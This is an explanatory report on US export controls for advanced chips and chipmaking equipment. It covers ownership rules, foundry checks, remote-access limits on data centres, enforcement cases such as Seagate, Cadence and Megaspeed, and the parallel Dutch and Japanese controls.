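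The equipment version of the foreign direct product rule has since brought many advanced tools directly under the EAR, leaving less for the limits on US persons to cover. Those limits still matter for goods that the equipment version does not list, such as process chemicals and some older tools, when they go to an advanced factory.

### Companies that a listed company owns

For most of the Entity List's history, BIS treated a subsidiary as separate from its listed parent. An exporter could sell to an unlisted subsidiary without a licence, although BIS considered the connection to the parent a warning sign. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS found and listed that firm too.

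BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025 to end this practice. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same licence requirements as its listed owners if they own 50 percent or more of it. The rule applies to owners on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, and to owners sanctioned under some Treasury programmes. The US Treasury has long used a similar ownership test for financial sanctions.

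The 50 percent can come from several owners, who need not have any connection with each other. Suppose that Alpha and Beta are unrelated Chinese companies, both on the Entity List:

1. Alpha owns 30 percent of a company called Gamma, and Beta owns 20 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers Gamma.
2. Gamma owns 60 percent of Delta. Since the rule covers Gamma, it covers Delta as well. Multiplying the shares along the chain would give Alpha and Beta only 30 percent of Delta, but that is not how the test works.
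3. Alpha owns 40 percent of Epsilon and no other listed company owns a share. The rule does not cover Epsilon, and it does not cover a company that Epsilon owns outright.

If Alpha and Beta had different licence requirements, the stricter set would apply to Gamma. In the third case, BIS would still regard Alpha's 40 percent stake as a warning sign and expect the seller to look for other links, such as shared directors. Under what BIS called "Red Flag 29", a seller that knew Epsilon had a listed owner but could not find out the size of that owner's stake would have to resolve the question or apply for a licence, much as if the stake were known to be large enough to trigger the rule.

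A screening program that only compares names with the Entity List cannot apply the 50 percent ownership test. The seller needs to know who owns the buyer at every level on the date of the sale, what percentage each owner holds, and whether each owner is listed. Privately held companies often do not publish this information. An investor may also hold shares in its own name on behalf of someone else, and ownership through investment funds can be several levels deep. Last year's ownership chart may give the wrong answer, because selling 1 percent of a company's shares can reduce a listed owner's stake from 50 percent to 49.

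One argument against the 50 percent rule is that ownership is only a rough guide to whether goods will reach a listed company. The rule can cover a subsidiary that makes kitchen appliances and never passes anything to its parent, but miss a distributor in which the parent has no stake but which passes on everything to it. The argument for the rule is that BIS cannot investigate companies as quickly as their owners can register new ones. The rule makes sellers do part of that investigation, which burdens ordinary trade as well as evasion.

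BIS enforced the Affiliates Rule for only about six weeks. It suspended the rule on November 10, 2025 as part of the truce with China, which had added its own 50 percent test to its rare earth controls that October. BIS later moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. It has not withdrawn the rule and says it will consider the public comments on it in future rulemaking. If BIS takes no further action, the licence requirements will apply again in January 2027. Until then, the rule does not require a licence to supply an unlisted subsidiary, but a company signing a contract for delivery that spring has good reason to ask about ownership now.

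### What a chip factory must assume about its customers

A chip manufacturer can also unknowingly take part in an evasion scheme. It makes chips from a customer's design file and sends them elsewhere for packaging, but the customer may be acting for someone else. This happened when chips that TSMC had made for another company were found in a Huawei processor.

In January 2025, BIS responded to requests from the public for clearer checks with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies to sell.) The presumption that a logic chip is a powerful data-centre chip applies to certain chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a later one. A foundry or packaging company can overcome it by one of three routes:

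- BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed the chip.
- The foundry itself packages the chip and confirms that it has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors for everything in the finished package. A company estimates the number by multiplying the area of each piece of silicon by the transistor density the manufacturing process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has about 25 billion and is within the limit, but a package containing two of them has about 50 billion and exceeds it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a recent high-end phone processor has around 20 billion.

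The limit will rise as ordinary chips become denser, to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff. These higher limits apply only to packages without high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need and phones generally do not.

이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* that small design companies without BIS's approval relied most on the transistor count. The approved list had 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them South Korean, including Samsung. A Chinese company could get around the control by setting up a design firm in Southeast Asia and dividing a large AI processor into several smaller chips. Each chip could pass the transistor test, and a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan could make them without a licence.

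The November 2026 rule closed both transistor routes to any designer located in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. These designers can use only the first route, so they need BIS's approval or authorisation.

Suppose an independent Malaysian company designs a 7-nanometre car chip with 12 billion transistors, and Samsung makes it in South Korea. Before November 2026, an approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count, and Samsung could send the finished chips to Malaysia without a licence. Confirming the count no longer exempts the chip, even though it is clearly too small to be an AI processor. Unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, Samsung must treat it as a data-centre chip, which needs a licence for Malaysia.

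A foundry therefore has to find out who really designed a chip, where that company is and who its ultimate parent is before it looks at the chip itself. Ownership is the hardest of these to establish, because front companies exist to hide it. The transistor count is also hard to apply, because a foundry that makes only the silicon may not know how many pieces another company will put in one package, or whether that company will add high-bandwidth memory.

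The new restriction makes the foundry's answer depend less on facts that a customer can manipulate, but it also treats honest designers in five countries like suspected front companies. The wait for approval could lead a foundry to turn down a small firm's order and choose a customer from Taiwan or the United States instead.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also changed who can buy finished AI chips and how buyers can use them. It replaced BIS's much more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

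That rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country. Companies in 18 allied countries and partners could buy chips with few restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, could expect refusals. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, were each limited to about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100 processors.

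Some sales did not count towards the limits. A licence exception for small orders, called low processing performance, let a single buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large data-centre companies could apply for a standing authorisation, of which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two kinds. A "universal" authorisation allowed companies from the United States and certain allies to build data centres around the world. A "national" one covered specified locations and was open to any company headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries. Neither could be used for a data centre in an arms-embargoed country.

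The rule's control on AI model weights covered only the most advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

BIS wanted to keep chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The plan suited the first aim because a Chinese buyer could not simply move its orders from one unrestricted country to the next. But it also put limits on dozens of friendly governments that had done nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and American partners protested before BIS dropped the plan in May 2025.

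The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement and the exception for small orders, and restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS kept an exception for sales connected with chip manufacturing.

### Chinese customers of foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and for years American rules allowed this. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

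The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first addressed remote access to chips through the conditions of individual licences. In January 2026 it set terms for certain exports of advanced chips. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. These terms applied only to chips that needed such a licence.

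The November 2026 rule is more general. It creates an end-use control on the chips, and still does not define renting out computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS will review applications case by case. It calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for selling chips to the same companies.

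"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Morrison Foerster explain that the test concerns the computing power to which these customers have access, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Dividing 12 million by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips at the threshold. The following figures use Nvidia's published speeds:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
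|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure is based on Nvidia's speed for 4-bit training. A standard rack of the B200's generation holds 72 chips, so a customer that rents five racks exceeds the limit.

The largest AI companies train their models on clusters more than a hundred times bigger, but a cluster within the threshold can still do substantial work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the main training run for its 2024 model V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same TPP. That run would take about five months on 760 of these chips. The threshold will correspond to fewer chips as chips get faster, because BIS did not schedule increases as it did for transistor counts.

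If a Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s in its data centre rents 500 of them to an AI company in Beijing, the rented chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the customer raises its order to 800, the total rises to 12.6 million, which is above it. The Malaysian company then needs a licence, because the change in how the data centre uses the chips counts as an in-country transfer, even though nobody has moved or sold them. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American supplier.

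The company could try to stay below the limit by providing 400 chips at that site and 400 at a second one. This would not work if the two are "linked data centres", meaning facilities on a common network that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. Many cloud companies build their networks this way. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to customers from Macau and the D:5 countries. The Beijing company could also rent 400 chips from each of two unconnected operators. The threshold as described does not obviously cover that arrangement, and each operator might not know about the other rental.

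The control has no de minimis level, so an American-origin chip remains covered even after a Taiwanese manufacturer builds it into an otherwise foreign server, however small the chip's share of the server's value. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule covers those. Together, the two rules leave almost no way to take an advanced chip out of American jurisdiction by building it into another product.

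Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, are exempt because BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be difficult to apply because the same chips can be used to recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. To rely on it, an operator would need to know what its customer is running, and many cloud companies promise customers that they won't monitor this.

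The seller of the chips must judge, when it sells them, who the data centre's customers will be. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. The control also covers indirect access, so an operator that rents chips to a Singaporean cloud company may have to ask whether that company rents them out again, and to whom. If there are two or three resellers in between, the operator may have no contract with the final user and no right to demand this information.

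BIS's introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. It refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If customers' use is combined, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold, although none would come near it alone. An operator therefore cannot safely assume that each customer has a separate allowance.

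Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which suggests that an operator could lose access to new chips. Whether its existing service was lawful is a separate dispute. BIS makes several claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster call these claims contestable. The operators have a strong argument, because BIS told the industry in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that cloud computing was outside its rules.

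BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen another body write a BIS rule. BIS officials will still have to answer questions about the rule. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as subjects for comment.

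### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS justifies this by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

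This requirement has no minimum amount of computing power. The Malaysian company with 2,000 H100s would need a licence to import one more, even if all its customers were Malaysian hospitals. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they file reports, which are monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor. That may be reasonable if American companies are easier for BIS to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage regardless of how carefully the local company checks its customers.

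The country test is the simplest of these rules for a seller to apply, because the seller mainly needs to know where the chips will end up and who the recipient's ultimate parent is. The final destination can still be uncertain, though. A distributor in Taiwan may sell servers to a company in Australia that has data centres there and in Indonesia, and the buyer may not decide where to install them until they arrive. If the buyer later moves them from Australia to Indonesia, that is a reexport, and the buyer itself needs the licence.

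BIS can also put pressure on governments. The Commerce Department will monitor which countries tolerate evasion of the rule, and it says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. A Malaysian company with careful records could lose access to chips because its government failed to police other companies. The rule does not define "tolerate", so neither the company nor its government can know in advance how much enforcement would be enough.

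## How the United States enforces its rules abroad

Many foreign companies follow American export rules because they need something the US government can cut off, such as American machines, dollar payments or American customers. A company that needs none of these can often ignore the rules, even when they legally apply to it. BIS agents cannot search a data centre in Malaysia or arrest its manager, and an American court is unlikely to collect a fine from a company that owns nothing in the United States.

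### What the seller knew

Several of the rules apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, a particular fact, such as that Huawei will receive the goods. A seller who is aware that the fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, and BIS can infer this awareness if a company disregarded what it had already learned. If a rule has no knowledge requirement, BIS can impose a civil penalty even for an honest mistake. A criminal conviction, however, requires proof that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

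In July 2025, the design-software company Cadence settled a case that depended on what it had reason to know about a customer. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the bureau's page of press releases, Cadence supplied $45.3 million of hardware, software and technology to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The name was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence equipment was on the university's campus, and the supposed customer shared staff with the university. Cadence eventually froze the account but agreed to transfer the contracts to another company linked to the university. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, quotes BIS's finding of "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further diligence". Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel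 criminal case, and its penalties and forfeitures totaled $140 million.

The German engineering company Bosch knew that it was selling motion sensors and car software to Huawei, but its small export-control team did not realize that a 2020 American rule covered these products. The foreign direct product rule applied because two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had used chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology. Misunderstanding the rule did not excuse Bosch, because the knowledge condition concerns whether the seller knows who is buying, not whether it knows what the law requires.

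### Fines and prosecutions

The maximum civil penalty per violation is a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in anything subject to the EAR. For a manufacturer that relies on American tools, such an order could be much worse than a fine.

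The best-known penalty under the foreign direct product rule concerns hard disk drives. When BIS tightened the Huawei version of the rule in August 2020, only three companies made these drives. Two of them, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, announced it would continue and became Huawei's only supplier. BIS (2023) counted 429 violations by Seagate's American and Singaporean companies over the next 13 months, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. Seagate had also extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more drives than it otherwise could have. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million and undergo several years of audits. BIS also imposed a suspended five-year denial order, which it could activate if Seagate broke the terms.

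Penalties have varied widely as a share of the sales:

| Case | Unlicensed sales | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum penalty. Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* describes the company as the first to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy.

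Seagate's penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of the company's net profit on the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company that cares only about money only if it expects to be fined at least half the time. If BIS caught one such seller in four, violations would still be profitable on average. The threat of a denial order changes this calculation for a large manufacturer, but not for a trading firm whose owners can close it and open another.

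All four companies also had substantial business in the United States, so they had good reason to settle. A fine against a small foreign reseller may be impossible to collect, and a criminal charge matters mainly if the accused travels to a country that will extradite them. In December 2018, for example, Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at Washington's request, on fraud charges connected with business in Iran.

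### Inspections on foreign soil

BIS can carry out end-use checks, in which American officials visit a buyer's site to find out whether it still has the goods and uses them as promised. The officials need the host government's consent. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can restrict trade with a company whose government prevents a check, and can move the company to the Entity List if the delay continues. Companies can also obstruct checks themselves. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS was listing 26 parties for offences that included avoiding end-use checks.

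The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, depended on this kind of cooperation. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after identifying possible diversion of chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site together and interviewed the company's former chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

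Singapore's help has limits because a transaction can violate American rules without violating Singapore's, so the two governments could examine the same evidence and reach different results. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). It had already investigated the former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution.

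Officials can count the chips in a building during an inspection, but the owner may move them later, and the count doesn't show who uses them over the internet. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors.

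In Washington, the case has raised doubts about the investigators' independence. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had contacted the department's investigators in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. Nvidia told the investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could communicate with them. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on November 19, 2026, to ask whether the department had let Nvidia interfere in the investigation. They requested documents and answers by December 1, and asked whether officials had halted the inquiry or passed it to the Justice Department.

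BIS replied that it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, as an American company would. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. A supplier has legitimate reasons to speak to investigators, since it holds the sales records they need. But it also has a commercial interest in the outcome, so Congress can fairly examine contact that goes through the agency's political head.

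### Listing the offender

BIS can put a company on the Entity List without winning a case against it. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Each entry covers everything subject to the EAR, and license applications face a presumption of denial. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion occurred.

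Listing works well against a company with no American presence because it acts through the company's suppliers, so BIS does not need to seize anything or persuade a foreign court. BIS can also list foreign suppliers that sell to a listed company. In March 2025 it added two Chinese companies for selling products to Huawei, Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon and other listed parties.

Listing a company does little about goods it has already received. Megaspeed's main supply had ended 17 months before it was listed, when Nvidia stopped selling to it. Listing also weakens deterrence, because the threat of being listed gives a Chinese supplier a reason to be careful about dealing with Huawei, and once listed it has less to lose.

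Diplomacy also limits the blacklist. Li (2026) reported in June, in *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma*, that Washington had held back from listing the Chinese memory maker CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 others while it tried to contain tensions with Beijing. Companies that expect such restraint have less reason to fear being listed.

### Suppliers, banks and customers

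How much a company fears American enforcement depends on what it buys and who its customers are. A modern chip factory needs replacement parts, software updates and visits from service engineers throughout its life, and much of this comes from American firms. Banks may also refuse payments that look suspicious, because the EAR forbid anyone to finance or service an item if they know that its sale has broken or will break the rules. Large American customers may avoid a supplier that could lose its licences.

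TSMC depends on the United States in all these ways, and it has obeyed American instructions quickly. In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC-made chip inside that matched a design TSMC had manufactured for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nanometres or below to China, according to Claims Journal (2025).

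Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the matter. If the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales, a fine of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million. BIS had announced no penalty or settlement with TSMC by November 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the investigation is still open, because BIS does not routinely announce when it drops a case. Proving a violation of the Huawei version of the rule would require evidence that TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was behind Sophgo's order. Washington must also be careful with its strongest sanctions, because a denial order against TSMC would cut off Nvidia and much of the American technology industry from their main manufacturer.

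TSMC's caution now extends to ordinary products. It reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers after the November 2026 rule made it harder to show that a chip is not an AI processor (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The affected manufacturing processes are about a decade old, and their products include chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS had not banned such chips, so TSMC had to decide how much risk to take on each order, and a lost sale costs it much less than another investigation.

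The United States has little to withhold from a Chinese components maker that sells only to Chinese factories, uses Chinese or second-hand machines and receives payment in yuan, even though its products may be subject to the EAR. Many resellers fall between these cases. They depend on American technology as much as TSMC does, because they would have no business without American chips, but they have no long-term position to protect and can disappear after a few profitable orders.

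### Korean-owned factories in China

Dependence on American equipment also lets Washington influence factories that it could not shut by inspection or prosecution. Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's memory plants in Wuxi and Dalian all use American equipment. In 2023 BIS gave both companies "validated end-user" status, which let them bring in most American goods, software and technology without separate licences.

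BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end this status and gave the companies 120 days after publication to apply for licences. It said it intended to approve licences to operate existing factories, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. Its stated reason for ending the status was fairness, since no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege.

BIS now decides what the owners may add to factories they have already paid for. Memory makers cut their costs by moving to denser chips every few years, so a factory that cannot be upgraded gradually loses its value. The owners could also need a licence to sell their machines to a Chinese company. Buying equipment from Japan or the Netherlands would only partly solve the problem, because those governments have their own controls and a production line needs many kinds of tools.

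The threat to refuse upgrades is more credible than a threat to close the factories. Cutting off routine parts would disrupt the world's memory supply and damage companies from an allied country, while refusing a new generation of tools would cause harm more gradually. South Korea's government can lobby for its companies, but the United States decides whether to issue the licences.

### How many chips get through

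Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China in violation of the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It drew on press investigations and other evidence about individual deals. The range is so wide that smuggling could be anything from a minor problem to a major source of China's computing power.

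PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* reports a larger estimate for the TSMC case, that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, which likely ended up with Huawei. This figure comes from matching production to a design, not from tracing each chip to its user, so it is closer to an upper limit than a count. It also cannot be added to the smuggling estimate, because the two cover different products. Huawei's chips came from a contract manufacturer through what may have been a false customer, while smugglers mostly resell finished processors from companies such as Nvidia.

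Estimates of smuggling will become harder to interpret. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, so an H200 in a Chinese data centre no longer suggests a violation by itself. The estimates also exclude chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents them.

### Whether BIS can keep up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million when the current expansion began. Miller & Chevalier report that the bureau's enforcement budget rose by $44 million in fiscal year 2026, and that the bureau began hiring agents and overseas officers. For 2027, BIS has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialist engineers.

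Critics can point out that the rules have grown faster than BIS's capacity to enforce them. BIS now expects sellers to trace chips inside machines, ownership through several companies and the customers of data centres anywhere in the world, and it has to check at least some of their answers. Miller & Chevalier describe high staff turnover, slower licensing and less contact with the public. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Higher penalties with less guidance are bad for companies like Bosch, which broke a rule it had failed to understand. On November 20, 2026, President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials.

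However, BIS does not need to inspect every transaction, because only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines for them, and most of these companies have too much to lose by breaking the rules. Two of the three makers of hard drives stopped supplying Huawei without being fined. A broad rule can therefore change a lot of trade with few investigators if it applies to companies like these.

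It works much less well for the resale of finished chips, because the sellers are numerous and replaceable. The detection record is also discouraging. Seagate announced its intentions publicly, Bosch reported itself after four years of sales, and a private laboratory found the TSMC silicon. More agents abroad would help more with resellers than higher fines, because fines deter only those who expect BIS to find them. On November 12, 2026, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address smuggling as well as remote access. Four days later, the November rule addressed remote access and gave BIS another set of customers to check.

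## What allied governments adopted

Dutch and Japanese customs officers can stop a chipmaking machine from leaving for China, but American inspectors abroad cannot. The United States therefore pressed both governments to adopt their own controls, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023. The deal was informal and the parties did not publish its terms, according to Rogowsky's *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026). The Netherlands and Japan then added machines to their control lists. They did not claim control over foreign-made goods, list Chinese chip companies or restrict their citizens' work for Chinese factories.

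### The Netherlands

The Dutch government was already keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China. According to a March 2025 CSIS survey of allied law, the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders to do so in 2019 by showing them classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons. The ministry also cited an "emphatic appeal" from the United States.

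In 2023 the Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree gives the Article 9 power to the trade minister, so the minister did not need a new law. The minister's order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, 2023), took effect on September 1, 2023. It covers certain lithography machines, three kinds of thin-film deposition tool, protective films for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and the equipment that makes those protective films.

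Any lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres needs a licence, which includes every extreme ultraviolet machine. Other machines need one only if they meet two conditions. The first concerns the smallest feature the machine can print, in nanometres:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a calculated minimum feature size of about 36 nanometres, within the limit of 45. A non-immersion machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 has a minimum of about 52 nanometres, which is above the limit, so it needs no licence under this entry.

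The second condition concerns overlay, or how accurately the machine aligns a new layer with the one beneath it. The 2023 order covered only machines accurate to 1.50 nanometres or better, so ASML could still sell its older immersion models without a Dutch licence. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the control to two of these models, the 1970i and 1980i. Digital Watch's *ASML export rules tightened as Netherlands prioritises safety* describes this as bringing control back from the United States. BIS had controlled such machines through its zero de minimis threshold, which stopped applying once the Netherlands had its own control. ASML expected no effect on its earnings, which is plausible because it already needed American permission for many of these sales.

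In April 2025, the Dutch government extended its export controls to measuring and inspection equipment and to software for optimising lithography. The trade minister's announcement, *Klever* (2025), describes the additions as a very limited number of technologies and goods.

To get a licence, an exporter tells Dutch customs where the machine is going, who will receive it and who will use it. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can later revoke it for foreign or security policy reasons. The government expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year after that, so officials have time to examine each one.

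The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the policy "country-neutral", and the order does not mention China. Officials assess each application by the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. They can therefore approve a sale to one Chinese factory and refuse the same machine to another, whereas an American applicant often faces a presumption of denial.

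Spare parts "specially designed" for a controlled machine need a licence, as do related software and technology. By November 2025 the list also covered equipment that raises the output of certain immersion machines by 1 percent or more. A repair that uses only ordinary parts and no controlled technology generally needs no licence, because the EU restricts services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

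The Dutch government can still limit servicing by refusing licences for parts. CSIS reports an allegation that the government declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for machines already in China. Any such refusal cannot have been complete, because ASML was still servicing machines there in November 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that month that ASML had more than 300 systems in China.

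### Japan

Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 of the act covers goods and lets the government act alone when an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". Article 25 covers technology. The controls apply to 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Japan's list was broader than the first Dutch one because Japanese companies make tools for most stages of chip production.

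Japan's trade minister said the government did not have "one particular country in mind", but exporters could use simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and territories and needed individual licences for China. German officials similarly told CSIS that Germany's national controls apply to every country in theory but effectively exempt EU members and other allies. Controls with neutral wording can therefore still fall mainly on China. Japan's licensing policy was nevertheless milder than the American one. CSIS cites a July 2023 Reuters report that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial.

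In September 2024 Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips, to its export controls. In January 2025 it announced plans to control 21 more items, including further chipmaking tools. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

Japan controls goods by list, so a spare part needs a licence only if the list covers it or the part is for a weapons programme. Japan restricts services only when they support weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese engineer can therefore repair an etching machine in Shanghai without a licence if the job involves no controlled part or technology.

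In February 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate about the gaps in the three-way deal. The Dutch and Japanese governments would not restrict their citizens' work for advanced Chinese factories or put Chinese companies on a restricted list, and they had no specific control on goods for Chinese toolmakers. A Japanese supplier could sell a precision pump that was not on a control list to a Chinese company developing its own etching machine, while an American competitor might need a licence for the same sale.

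### What the United States offered in return

Since December 2024, advanced tools shipped from certain countries have been exempt from BIS licence requirements under both the equipment version of the foreign direct product rule and the matching zero de minimis threshold. A company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot use the exemption.

A country can qualify by being listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) or by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones on the same tools. The list names 33 countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. South Korea and Taiwan are not on it, so they would have to adopt equivalent controls.

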